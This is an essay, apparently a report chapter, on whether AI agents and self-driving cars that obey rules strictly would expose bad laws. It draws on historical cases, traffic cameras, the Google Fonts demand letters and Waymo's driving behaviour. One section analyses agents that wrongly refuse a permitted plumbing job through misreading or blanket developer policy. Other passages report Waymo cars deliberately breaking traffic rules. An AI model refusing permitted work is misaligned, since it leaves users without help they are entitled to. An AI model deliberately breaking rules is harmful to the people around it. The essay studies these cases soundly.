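AI agents would be similarly centralised, since copies of one agent would tend to read a rule the same way. But Morse's compliance software produces tax returns and wage records, which officials can demand to see. An agent that applied for a tap permit would also leave a document at the town hall. If it declined the job instead, the only trace might be a line in the developer's private logs. Refusals would form a public record only if somebody required or persuaded developers to report them. Each report would need to include the clause, the agent's reading of it and enough facts for an outsider to check, while protecting the user's privacy.

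Officials hoping to prune a council's rules would also have to search the reports for places where the law requires too much. Morse's government looks for places where software lets people do less than the law requires, and the same office might have little interest in both searches. Centralisation doesn't guarantee that anyone looks, either. Robohub reports that Harry Surden, who chaired the 2013 session on the speed-limit experiment, pointed out that the tax program TurboTax embodies many judgments about the law that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question. Hartzog and colleagues suggest that a system that flags far more violations than before may produce "systemic apathy" unless officials also automate their response. A council with 40,000 reported refusals on file could become just as indifferent.

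### Asking models what a rule costs

Officials might not need to wait for refusals if AI models could estimate how much work it would take to obey a rule. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) tried this on two new rules under California's consumer privacy law. One requires businesses to assess the privacy risks of some of their uses of personal data. The other requires them to tell people when software makes significant decisions about them and to let them opt out. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours a company would need to comply.

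| Hours per business in the first year | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |

The official estimate for risk assessments is 18 to 36 hours in each later year. The estimates from Claude and Grok are 150 to 240 hours, and ChatGPT's is 40 to 150. Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low.

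The first-year figures support that conclusion only if one trusts the estimates from Claude and Grok over those from ChatGPT, whose range for automated decisions lies mostly below the official one. The estimates varied even more for a proposed federal reporting rule. Claude put the first-year burden at 1,140 hours, Grok at 380 and ChatGPT at 280, while the official estimate was 333. None of these estimates came from observing a company comply. The models were playing compliance officers, and may well have repeated complaints that real compliance officers have published. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and treats them as a gut check.

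The official estimates are also a poor basis for comparison. California's economists spoke to people in the industry about risk assessments, but for automated decisions they relied largely on their own understanding of how the rules compared. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. If the models' estimates and the official ones are both guesses, the gap between them cannot show which rules are too expensive.

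Agents that did the work could replace some of this guesswork with records of the steps each rule required. The hours they spent would be a poor guide to how long the work takes a person, since agents can fill in forms much faster. Hours of compliance work also measure mainly the burden of paperwork, so for the tap permit they would leave out both the three-week wait and any floods the rule prevents.

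### Three ways to be refused a tap

Suppose three householders ask their agents to have a kitchen tap replaced on Saturday, and all three agents decline. The first agent has correctly read "any alteration" in the town's code to include replacing a tap. The second has overlooked a definition forty pages later that excludes replacing a fitting with one of the same kind. The third agent's developer got into trouble over a gas leak and now tells its agents to refuse any plumbing job without written approval from the town. The first case calls for changing the rule, the second for correcting the agent's reading, and the third for persuading the developer to relax its policy. Yet none of the householders gets a new tap, and all three may have received much the same explanation.

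Counting refusals would not distinguish between these causes. If a thousand householders use copies of the second agent, the council will hear a thousand complaints that all come from one misreading. Agreement between agents from different developers would be better evidence, but not conclusive. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and developers may adopt the same policy because they fear the same lawsuit. Agents might also disagree because the clause is vague, which would be a fault in the rule.

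A council could check by having its lawyer reread the code for a random sample of a hundred refusals. If the lawyer found that the rule required a permit in only forty of them, the council would know that the rule accounted for about two in five refusals and that most of the annoyance had another source. The review would take the lawyer a few days. The council would also need the agent's reasoning and any instructions from its developer, since a refusal that cites a clause may come from a company policy. The developer holds those records, and if it had made the mistake, it would prefer that householders blame the council.

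## Has strict enforcement led to repeal before?

Even if the lawyer's review clears both the agents and their developer, and the council accepts that its permit rule is at fault, the council might still do nothing. The belief that strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed is much older than AI. Its best-known statement comes from US President Ulysses S. Grant, who said in his first inaugural address, on 4 March 1869, that he knew no way to get bad or obnoxious laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution".

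Grant's idea was probably not new. Popik shows in *The best way to get a bad law repealed is to enforce* that a Boston newspaper printed much the same advice five weeks before his speech, and that later books of quotations credited it to Abraham Lincoln without evidence. The day after the speech, an Indianapolis newspaper argued that rigid enforcement works because it makes the country feel how bad the law is. Grant gave no example. He was promising to execute every law, including those he disliked, and the remark made that promise easier for opponents of a law to accept.

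One can test his claim by asking, for each case, how strict the enforcement was, whom it burdened, whom those people blamed, and what changed as a result.

Grant himself provided an example within days. The Tenure of Office Act of 1867 stopped a president from removing many officials without the Senate's consent, and Grant wanted it repealed. He let it be known that while the Act stood he would fill only vacant posts and leave his predecessor's appointees in office. This went further than the Act required, much as a work-to-rule does, and it hurt Republican senators whose supporters were waiting for those jobs. The House voted for repeal on 9 March. The Senate would not agree to full repeal, but on 5 April Grant signed a compromise that gave him most of what he wanted, and Congress repealed the rest in 1887.

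His method succeeded in that case, but the case was unusually easy. The people burdened by the law could influence those able to change it, and everybody knew which law was responsible. Householders waiting for taps would not have that influence, and the law responsible would not be obvious to everyone.

### New York's dry Sundays

In 1895, Theodore Roosevelt tried strict enforcement on a much larger public as head of New York City's police board. A state law banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, and saloonkeepers paid the police to ignore it. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *NYC Police Commissioner*, Roosevelt thought that legislators should repeal the law if it was unjust, but that he had to enforce it without exception until they did.

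New York's Sunday closing law was well suited to test Grant's claim that strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed. According to a 2012 Washington Times review of Richard Zacks's book *Island of Vice*, the city had about 8,000 saloons, and the Brooklyn Eagle estimated that 95 percent of residents wanted saloons open for at least part of Sunday. A leading brewer predicted that 2,000 saloons would close and 4,000 bartenders would lose their jobs. The brewer had good reason to exaggerate, but the effect of enforcement would still have been obvious across the city.

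The burden fell mostly on people who worked six days a week and had only Sunday free to drink. Hotel restaurants and private clubs could keep serving alcohol, so wealthier New Yorkers lost little. German-American families, who often spent Sundays in beer gardens, were especially angry.

Much of that anger was directed at Roosevelt. Newspapers that had admired him printed hostile cartoons and editorials, and fellow Republicans urged him to back down. In November many German voters deserted the reformers, and Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine that Roosevelt had hoped to weaken, won the city's elections.

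The Republican legislature refused to repeal the ban. The Washington Times attributes this to Republicans' pleasure at a voter backlash against Tammany, but Tammany's victory makes that explanation doubtful. A simpler explanation is that many legislators represented rural and churchgoing districts where Sunday closing was popular and did not inconvenience voters. The city's drinkers could not vote those legislators out.

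In March 1896 the legislature changed the law but kept the Sunday ban for saloons, contrary to what Grant's claim would suggest. The Raines Law, named after its sponsor in the state senate, also raised the price of a liquor licence and let hotels serve drinks with meals on Sundays. A building needed ten bedrooms to qualify as a hotel, so saloonkeepers promptly put up partitions and furnished ten tiny bedrooms. Some met the meal requirement with a sandwich that nobody was expected to eat, which the waiter then carried to the next table. Roosevelt later wrote of a magistrate who accepted seventeen beers and one pretzel as a meal.

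Proprietors needed income from the bedrooms, and many rented them to prostitutes and their customers. By 1905 reformers had founded the Committee of Fourteen to close the "Raines Law hotels". New York's Sunday ban remained law, although people could buy beer on Sundays again.

The hotels suggest that strict obedience to a rule's wording puts little pressure on legislators when there is an easy way around it. An AI agent that followed the Sunday law to the letter would have refused to open a saloon on Sundays, but it might well have advised the owner to build ten bedrooms.

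### Cameras

Roosevelt needed police officers at thousands of doors, and they enforced the law less strictly once he left. Traffic cameras can keep monitoring the same spot, so they are a better test of whether strict enforcement changes a rule when that enforcement doesn't depend on one stubborn official.

At the end of September 2023, Zurich banned cars from 60 metres of Langstrasse, a busy nightlife street, between 5:30 a.m. and 10 p.m. Drivers ignored the signs, so the city installed a camera. According to Le News' *More than 17000 drivers fined in a month on one Zurich street* (2024), the camera began operating on 8 January 2024 and led to 17,310 fines of 100 Swiss francs each in about a month. A city official was unhappy with the number and hoped it would drop as drivers learned about the ban.

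The number of fines from Zurich's Langstrasse camera fell slowly. De Boer reports in *Zurich scraps Langstrasse speed camera after issuing millions in fines* that monthly income from the camera fell from 1.73 million francs in January to 830,000 in April, so the number of fines roughly halved. Up to 500 drivers a day were still being fined before the city stopped issuing fines in June. The city kept the driving ban, promised clearer signs and said it might switch the camera back on.

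Drivers had paid about 4.5 million francs in fines in four months, but the ban remained. The city treated the fines mainly as evidence that drivers did not know about the ban. This was reasonable, because drivers could obey by taking another street, and the halving suggests that many learned to do so. Anna Schindler, Zurich's director of urban development, told Carey (2024), for *Zurich car ban sees 17,310 drivers fined in one month*, that the city was considering adjustments to the year-long trial. However, the first change was to the camera enforcement rather than to the ban.

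A similar argument broke out in the German city of Ludwigsburg in 2026. A bus-lane camera there went off 13,500 times in six weeks, or about 320 times a day, according to *Kritik an Busspur-Blitzer in Ludwigsburg reißt nicht ab* (Mathes, 2026). The city maintained that it had marked the lane well. The many violations did not settle whether buses should have their own lane, because drivers and officials could argue about the signs instead.

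Some American states have gone further and banned the cameras themselves. Maine, Mississippi and Montana did so in 2009, and Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019, though it let some cities finish existing contracts. Opponents complained that cities used the cameras to raise money and that tickets went to the car's owner even if someone else was driving. Running a red light remained illegal in all four states.

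These bans are only weak evidence against Grant, because nobody should expect a legislature to repeal the rule against running red lights. They do show that legislators can remove an irritating means of enforcement without changing the rule, and they may sometimes be right to do so. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher studied Houston, where voters rejected red-light cameras in 2010. Switching the cameras off led to more side-on crashes but fewer of other kinds, and Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the cameras had reduced total accidents or injuries.

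Speed limits are a fairer test, since plenty of drivers think they are too low. Arizona put speed cameras along its freeways in 2008, but many drivers ignored the tickets they got by mail. The state let the camera contract lapse in 2010 and kept the limits. The cameras had ticketed only drivers going at least 11 mph over the limit, so much speeding still went unpunished and drivers never found out how much of a burden full compliance would be.

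### The Google Fonts letters

An episode involving fonts comes closer to the hopeful argument, because software found violations of an obscure legal duty that almost nobody was enforcing. Google Fonts is a free library of more than 1,500 fonts. A website's owner can store copies on the site's own server or use *dynamic embedding*, in which each visitor's browser fetches the fonts from Google. Google's servers in the United States then receive the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection.

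On 20 January 2022 a regional court in Munich held that a website owner had violated the GDPR by passing on a visitor's IP address in this way without consent, and awarded the visitor €100. WP Tavern's *German Court Fines Website Owner for Violating the GDPR* reports that the court also threatened a fine of €250,000 for each further infringement, though it did not impose one. KPMG Law traces the German wave of demand letters to this ruling.

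That summer an Austrian lawyer acting for a single client began sending similar letters to businesses. *Rechtsmissbrauch bei Google Fonts gestoppt*, an article on the Austrian news site Pressefeuer, reports that each letter asked for €190 per website (€100 in damages and €90 in legal costs) and estimates that more than 10,000 firms were affected. Thiele (2023), a Salzburg lawyer, lists pharmacies, newspapers and health services among the recipients.

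In *Automated Private Enforcement*, Merane and Stremitzer (2025) tracked 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries over two years to measure how owners responded to the letters. Owners all over Europe may also have been changing their sites in response to the Munich ruling, so Merane and Stremitzer used *difference-in-differences* to estimate the letters' effect. This method subtracts the change in comparison countries from the change in Austria. For example, if violations had fallen by 26 percentage points in Austria and by 3 points elsewhere, the method would attribute 23 points to the letters.

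They estimated that noncompliance fell by 22.7 percentage points, or nearly half, within three months, which implies that somewhat over 45 percent of the Austrian sites had been embedding the fonts dynamically. The method assumes that Austria would otherwise have followed the same path as the comparison countries. Nobody can observe that directly, but it is hard to explain in another way why noncompliance suddenly nearly halved in one country just after thousands of its businesses received demands.

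A summary by Max Planck Law, also titled *Automated Private Enforcement*, adds that both specific and general deterrence mattered. Some owners changed their sites because they had received a letter, and others because they feared they might. The summary calls the noncompliance "alleged", and that caution later proved justified.

Germany soon had its own wave of letters, described in *VI ZR 258/24* (2025), an order by the Bundesgerichtshof, the country's highest civil court. A man used a web crawler, a program that searches websites automatically, to find sites that used dynamic embedding. A second program then visited each site in his name so that his IP address would go to Google. His lawyer wrote to the site's owner, offering to drop the matter for €170. The two men sent more than 100,000 such letters.

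Letters like these are worth sending even if most recipients refuse to pay. If one owner in fifty paid, 100,000 letters would bring in €340,000. Someone who had to find and visit each site by hand would probably never start sending them.

Recipients were angry mainly at the people behind the letters, not at the GDPR. By August 2022 Austria's chamber of commerce, WKO, was telling its members that the regional bar association had opened disciplinary proceedings against the lawyer and that many people had filed criminal complaints. Austria's data protection authority had started an inquiry. Thiele links to a later press report that the case had gone to prosecutors who specialise in economic crime. In December 2022 Berlin prosecutors searched the premises of the two men behind the German letters, on suspicion of fraud and extortion.

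The civil courts also mostly turned against the senders. In a 2023 Munich case published by Gesetze Bayern (2023), a website owner argued that the man demanding money had never visited the sites himself and so could not have felt any distress. The regional court, whose own ruling had set off the letters a year earlier, agreed that the man had no claim.

One German recipient paid the €170, read about the letters in the press and sued to get the money back. A local court in Hanover awarded him €70, and on appeal the regional court awarded the full sum. The appeal judges thought the IP address was not personal data in this case, because they saw no legal means for Google to identify the visitor. They also thought someone who deliberately provokes a violation deserves no compensation for it.

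The Bundesgerichtshof was less sure, and in August 2025 it suspended the case and put three sets of questions to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked when an IP address counts as personal data, whether a person can suffer damage from a violation they provoked in order to claim compensation, and whether a court can reject such a claim as an abuse of rights. The answers could end the business of mass demands, as heise's *Google Fonts Warning Wave* points out. In January 2026 a Vienna court held that systematic demands made for profit were abusive and that the sender had no right to damages, Pressefeuer reports. The chamber of commerce had paid for the recipient's case, and the ruling could still be appealed.

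Lawmakers did much less. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. The change might eventually help some website owners, but it was part of a wide package to simplify EU digital law, and the letters were at most a small reason for it.

Merane and Stremitzer conclude that automated private enforcement can push policymakers to adjust legal rules. Their data show strong pressure on website owners, but what followed supports only part of the prediction. Courts changed who could collect money for a violation but left the duty itself uncertain. By then, thousands of owners had spent time or money complying, and they had little reason to switch back because storing the fonts locally is a one-off job that visitors never notice.

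A law-following agent would produce the same result more quietly. If it accepted the first Munich ruling, it would store the fonts locally when it built a website, and its user might never hear of the issue. The letters caused an uproar largely because a stranger was demanding money. If an agent complied in advance, the user would have nobody to be angry with and no dispute to take to court.

### Two rules that legislators changed

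In January 1993 Zoë Baird, President Bill Clinton's nominee for US attorney general, withdrew after it emerged that she had employed two undocumented immigrants in her home and had not paid Social Security tax on their wages. The commerce secretary, Ron Brown, then admitted that he had not paid the tax for a household worker either. Reporters and senators began asking other nominees about their nannies and cleaners.

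The tax rule was obsolete. Anyone who paid a household worker $50 or more in a quarter owed the tax and had to file quarterly returns. Congress had set that figure in the early 1950s, when $50 bought several weeks of regular cleaning. By 1993 a family could reach it with a few evenings of babysitting, and most families either did not know about the tax or ignored it.

In October 1994, 21 months after Baird's withdrawal, Congress raised the threshold to $1,000 a year and let employers report the tax on their annual income tax return. It also exempted most household workers under 18. Prices had risen more than fivefold over the previous forty years, so the increase largely restored the original value of the old $200 threshold.

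This is the best example so far for the hopeful argument, since lawmakers simplified a real rule because violations of it had become embarrassing. But the rule was strictly applied only to a handful of people seeking high office, who lost jobs or reputations over it. The tax authority had not started to audit every household with a babysitter. As with the senators of 1869, the people affected were close to the lawmakers. They moved in the same circles as members of Congress, some of whom employed household workers themselves.

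Even then, the public blamed Baird first, and callers to Senate offices were furious that a wealthy lawyer had broken the law. The scandal exposed violations of two rules, and Congress relaxed only one, the $50 threshold. Hiring undocumented immigrants stayed illegal, although many households found that ban inconvenient too. Few voters cared about the threshold, but many supported the ban.

Congress's reform made the rule more sensible for household employers who complied, but most still did not pay the tax. The economist Brian Erard later estimated that only about one in twenty paid it.

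Lemonade stands involve much smaller sums. In 2015 police in Overton, Texas, closed a stand run by two sisters, aged seven and eight, who did not have a $150 permit. They were raising money for a Father's Day present. In 2018 Denver officials closed a stand run by young brothers after a complaint. Newspapers and television stations covered both stories, and a lemonade brand offered to pay children's fines. Utah passed a law to protect children's stands in 2017, Colorado and Texas did so in 2019, and other states followed.

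When inspectors closed children's lemonade stands, people blamed the officials and the permit rules, and hardly anybody blamed the children. Texas responded with an exemption. Its law stops cities from requiring a permit when someone under 18 sells lemonade on private property or in a park, but it doesn't cover adults who sell the same lemonade. The exemption let legislators please everyone without deciding whether the rules for small food businesses were too strict. The GDELT Project's *Will AI-Powered Law Enforcement Force Us To Rewrite Our Laws?* links these disputes to AI enforcement, but the shutdowns were too rare to resemble enforcement by a machine, since inspectors must have left a great many stands alone for each one they closed.

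The nanny tax and lemonade stand cases therefore suggest a different mechanism from Grant's. A few enforcements against people whom legislators knew or pitied influenced those legislators more than thousands of fines did in Zurich. If that holds for agents, a video of one refusing to help a nine-year-old sell lemonade might do more for repeal than 10,000 delayed taps. Developers would have a good reason to prevent such a video, perhaps by telling their agents to leave children's stands alone.

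### What famous cases leave out

These cases are all well known because something dramatic happened, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose officials start strictly enforcing 1,000 neglected town rules and councils repeal 30 of them within five years, while councils repeal 25 of 1,000 similar rules that stay neglected over the same period. Someone who looked only at the 30 repeals might credit strict enforcement with all of them, although it caused only about five.

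Rules that are rarely enforced are sometimes repealed too, as New York's adultery law eventually was. Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995, after huge numbers of drivers had broken it for about twenty years. These cases matter as much to Grant's claim as those with strict enforcement, because he called stringent execution the most effective method he knew for getting bad laws repealed, which compares it with other methods.

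Cases where strict enforcement doesn't change the rule are even easier to miss, because newspapers have little to report when people grumble, adapt and carry on. If such cases are common, the famous ones exaggerate the chance that strict enforcement leads to any change. Traffic cameras bias the picture in the other direction, because cities tend to put them where most people accept the rule. A low rate of repeal there is weak evidence of what would happen to a rule as pointless as requiring a permit for a tap.

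Researchers could get a better answer by applying Merane and Stremitzer's method to repeal. They could compare towns where automated compliance arrived early with similar towns where it arrived late, and count the rules that each council later repealed, narrowed or opened to exemptions. They would need to follow the towns for much longer than three months, since Congress took 21 months to raise one threshold.

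These seven cases can at least show how legislators, cities and courts respond when strict enforcement causes trouble. Lawmakers did not promptly repeal the whole rule in any of them.

| Case | How strict was enforcement? | Who bore the cost? | Whom or what did they blame? | What gave way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure of Office Act, 1869 | Stricter than the Act required | Senators and job-seekers | The Act | Congress loosened it within weeks |
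| New York's Sunday liquor ban, 1895 | Strict for saloons; hotels and clubs exempt | Working people, saloonkeepers | Mainly Roosevelt | The ban stayed, with a hotel loophole |
| Langstrasse driving ban, 2024 | Automatic at one spot | Fined drivers | Mainly poor awareness, in the city's view | The city stopped the fines and kept the ban |
| US traffic cameras, 2008–2019 | Automatic at some sites, often with a margin | Ticketed car owners | Cameras and the cities using them | States dropped cameras and kept the traffic rules |
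| Google Fonts, 2022–2026 | Mass automated demands | Website owners | The senders | Many owners complied; courts curbed the demands |
| Household employment tax, 1993–1994 | Strict only for prominent people | Nominees and officials | Baird, then the rule | Congress raised the threshold and simplified filing |
| Lemonade stands, 2015–2019 | Rare, highly publicised shutdowns | Children | Officials and permit rules | States exempted children |

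## What happened when cars were built to obey traffic law?

Roosevelt's police and Zurich's camera were attempts to make people obey the law. Self-driving cars are the closest example so far of machines that obey it in large numbers without enforcement. By late 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 100 million miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta. Traffic law is therefore a good place to check whether strict obedience exposes bad rules.

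Some traffic rules govern driving, such as stopping at a stop sign, while others govern equipment and procedure, such as what a driver must do after a breakdown. A driverless car can break a driving rule as easily as a person can, but it may be physically unable to obey a rule written for a driver with hands and feet. This largely explains why companies bent the driving rules and asked regulators for relief from the rules on equipment and procedure.

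### From caution to assertiveness

For years San Franciscans knew Waymos as the most polite cars in the city. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how they waited for everyone else at stop signs and let in drivers trying to get around a car turning left. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Until recently she would not take a Waymo downtown.

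By June 2025, Waymo's cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, according to the San Francisco news site SFist, which drew on a report in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Most human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, confirmed the change. Engineers were trying out such behaviours because cars that followed every traffic law were frustrating to ride in. He argued that assertive cars are also more predictable to the people around them, and that the company's data showed a gain in safety.

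In December another Waymo director, Chris Ludwick, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said the company had needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

Some of Waymo's new assertiveness was legal, since traffic law never required a car to let everybody else go first at a stop sign. Rolling towards a pedestrian who is still in the crosswalk is a violation, though few officers would act on it. Bindley also describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling and another that made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. Waymo would not discuss particular incidents, so outsiders cannot tell which were design choices and which were mistakes. Bindley's evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and nobody has published a count of violations before and after the change.

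Ludwick did give one example of a deliberate choice. Drivers may not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, most people cross the line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Ludwick presented this as a conflict between road rules. But California's ban on blocking traffic exempts a stop made "in compliance with law", so a strict reader could find no conflict and wait until the truck moved. Waymo chose the sensible result over the literal one, much as Lord Denning told rail workers to do in 1972.

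A strictly compliant car would have waited, and the drivers stuck behind it might have questioned whether the double yellow line belonged there. Waymo's change removed the queue without altering the road markings.

The company told Bindley that its cars are still designed to come to a full stop at stop signs, despite a second-hand report of one rolling through. Two days after her article appeared, Benjamin Wittes rode in one from San Francisco to Palo Alto, and it stopped completely at every sign. Wittes (2025), in *The Situation*, called it "a very prissy driver". He blamed the car's literalism and not the rule, although as editor of Lawfare, a publication about law and policy, he was better placed than most passengers to recognise a badly written one. In his view, every driver knows that a stop sign means slowing almost to a halt, looking around and being ready to stop, and no law could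 require something that subtle.

Wittes's trip took roughly 45 minutes to an hour longer than an Uber would have. Most of the delay probably came from Waymo's decision to keep the car off the highway and on city streets, and little of it from stop signs. Wittes understood this, but a passenger who did not might easily have blamed the traffic code.

Neither Bindley nor SFist mentions a state changing a speed limit, stop-sign rule or lane rule because self-driving cars obeyed it too strictly. Neither was surveying all fifty states' vehicle codes, though, so we don't know whether any state has done so. Waymo had little reason to ask for such a change, because it could get its cars moving with a software update, while changing a stop-sign rule would have taken a separate campaign in each state where it operated.

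Legislatures can change such rules when they want to. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, partly because magistrates complained that trivial cycling cases were clogging their courts. Waymo's cautious cars gave courts no violations to process, so officials had no similar reason to push for change.

### Tickets and recalls

Bending the rules also carried little penalty. The officers who saw the illegal U-turn, in San Bruno in September 2025, pulled the car over but could not issue a ticket, because California law at the time did not let police cite a car without a driver. Since July 2026 officers have been able to give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A company that receives many notices may make its cars more cautious again.

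Federal safety regulators had more influence over Waymo than the police did. They can pressure a company into a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. Waymo issued one in December 2025, after Austin's school district had counted at least 19 times that its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026. Another recall followed. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service because cars had driven through construction zones at speed.

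No published evidence connects these failures to the cars' new assertiveness. A car that drives into a flood has more likely failed to detect the danger than detected it and kept going. Waymo reports that its cars have had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that comparison doesn't show whether the assertive software is safer than the cautious software it replaced.

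Hardly anyone questioned whether cars should have to stop for school buses after the school-bus violations. People support that rule, so they wanted the cars to obey it better. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal standards for vehicles, now plans additional rules about driving behaviour. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that it wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends. According to the federal regulatory agenda, the tests for these competencies should be objective, practicable and repeatable. NHTSA will ask for public comment before it adopts the rules.

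Those tests could reveal a lot about traffic law. For example, to write a repeatable test for passing a stopped truck, officials would have to say whether the car may cross a double yellow line. But they could answer that only for automated vehicles and leave the rule unchanged for human drivers, who would continue to ignore it.

### Brake pedals and mirrors

Companies had a harder time breaking equipment rules than traffic rules. A driver who crosses a double yellow line will probably get away with it, but a manufacturer that sells thousands of cars without a required part will get caught. Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox robotaxi have no pedals. Federal law lets NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year from equipment rules, which is too few for a mass-market taxi.

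On 25 June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built exclusively for automated driving. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, says that Tesla and Zoox stand to benefit. Morrison said these vehicles would still have to brake as well as any other car, and that the proposal would remove only the part of the standard that dictates design. He also wants to remove or amend the mirror requirement for these vehicles. Federal standards do not require a steering wheel, but some refer to one indirectly, and he thinks those passages may need adjusting too.

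A further proposal in October would eliminate manual controls that a driverless vehicle does not need and allow blue-green lights to show other motorists that no human is driving, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, thinks the proposal suits Tesla suspiciously well and describes it as the only company with a car that has no steering wheel. Zoox's vehicle has none either, so the proposal would benefit more than one company, but still very few.

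These proposals amend the text of a federal standard, so they formally count as pruning. In practice they work like a permanent exemption for cars that a person cannot drive. All other cars will still need a brake pedal, which is sensible because the pedal is pointless only when nobody is there to press it. The brake-pedal rule was never an unworkable rule whose problems were hidden because people broke it, so it provides little evidence about whether strict obedience gets bad rules repealed. It does show that regulators can move quickly when a rule blocks a product they want on the road.

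### The warning triangle

The rule on warning triangles is a better test, because it may be a bad rule for people too. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic, federal rules require the driver to turn on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices at specified distances in front and behind. The usual devices are three reflective triangles, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot set out.

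Waymo and Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, for an exemption to use flashing amber beacons mounted on the cab. The request covered their trucks and those of companies in a similar position, provided the trucks had *Level 4* automation, which lets them drive without human help under defined conditions, such as on certain roads. FMCSA refused in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), published 21 months after it had invited public comment.

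The companies had submitted two studies. In one, which Waymo sponsored, 48 people drove round a closed track in Virginia and met a stopped truck in three places. They preferred the beacons to triangles as a sign that a truck had stopped. For the other, Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas interstate and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Similar proportions of drivers responded to beacons and to triangles, at similar distances. Neither report described the weather. FMCSA found the evidence insufficient for a nationwide, industry-wide exemption, particularly since the companies wanted permission to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness".

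Aurora sued in January 2025, calling the refusal "arbitrary" and "capricious", as SlashGear's *This Obscure Law Could Slow Autonomous Trucking To A Crawl* reports. It also found an expensive way to comply with the rule. In a statement carried by the truckers' magazine Land Line, the company said that its trucks were often only about ten minutes apart and that some had people aboard. If a driverless truck broke down, someone from another truck could often reach it and set out the triangles.

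This is strict compliance with a rule whose drafters plainly had not anticipated a machine obeying it. The burden fell on one company, which knew exactly which clause was responsible and could afford studies and lawyers. Jackson's argument about political retribution relied on many people being burdened, but one company with a good legal department was enough to keep this rule in dispute.

The dispute also drew attention to a risk that human drivers had been taking all along. Waabi, another developer of self-driving trucks, told FMCSA that it is "extremely dangerous" to make drivers climb out, walk beside moving traffic and set up a triangle 100 feet away, sometimes at night or in a storm. Waabi had a commercial reason to say so, but the Institute for Safer Trucking also described a significant risk to drivers. As the hopeful argument predicts, a machine that could not quietly skip the rule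 had led people to examine what the rule requires of everyone.

FMCSA changed its position in October 2025, after a change of president, and gave Aurora a three-month waiver. Aurora said it would drop its lawsuit, according to Truck Drivers US. The agency kept renewing the waiver while it considered a longer exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), which requests comments on that exemption, reports that in Aurora's first three months with the beacons, its 34 trucks drove over 500,000 miles and used the beacons for nearly ten hours in total, without a malfunction or a collision.

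Ten hours is very little data. Even if the beacons were so poor that another vehicle would hit a truck using them once in every 1,000 hours, ten hours would pass without a crash 99 times out of 100. Aurora's other evidence was the same two studies that FMCSA had found unpersuasive in 2024. The application described the beacons more precisely this time, and the waiver had shown that the agency could monitor them. But FMCSA granted that first waiver before the field data existed, so a new administration's enthusiasm for driverless vehicles probably mattered at least as much as the evidence.

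The exemption runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. According to Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, other companies with equivalent trucks can use it if they notify FMCSA and meet the conditions. The beacons need a backup power source and must come on within five minutes of a stop, half the time a human driver has to set out triangles. Operators may not carry passengers or hazardous materials under the exemption. They must file annual reports with FMCSA and report certain crashes to it within five days.

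The relief applies only to trucks with Level 4 automation. Aurora had suggested that FMCSA consider extending it to conventional trucks, but the agency did not, so human drivers who break down must still leave their cabs and walk, even in a snowstorm.

Many truckers defended the triangles instead of demanding the same relief. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, argued that Aurora's evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. CDLLife, a news site for truckers, quotes the owner of a three-truck fleet who pointed out that triangles need no power and stay visible when a truck's electrical system fails. These are reasonable concerns. But truckers, the people best placed to complain about the triangle rule, also had a competitive reason to support it. They compete with driverless trucks for work, and a rule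 that is hard for those trucks to obey protects them a little.

FMCSA can remove parts of this regulation, as it did in February 2026 when it took liquid-burning flares, an old alternative to triangles, off the list of permitted devices. It has been working on wider rules for automated trucks since at least 2024, but such rules were still only plans in a federal strategy published in September 2026 (Lockridge 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*).

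### New duties for operators and makers

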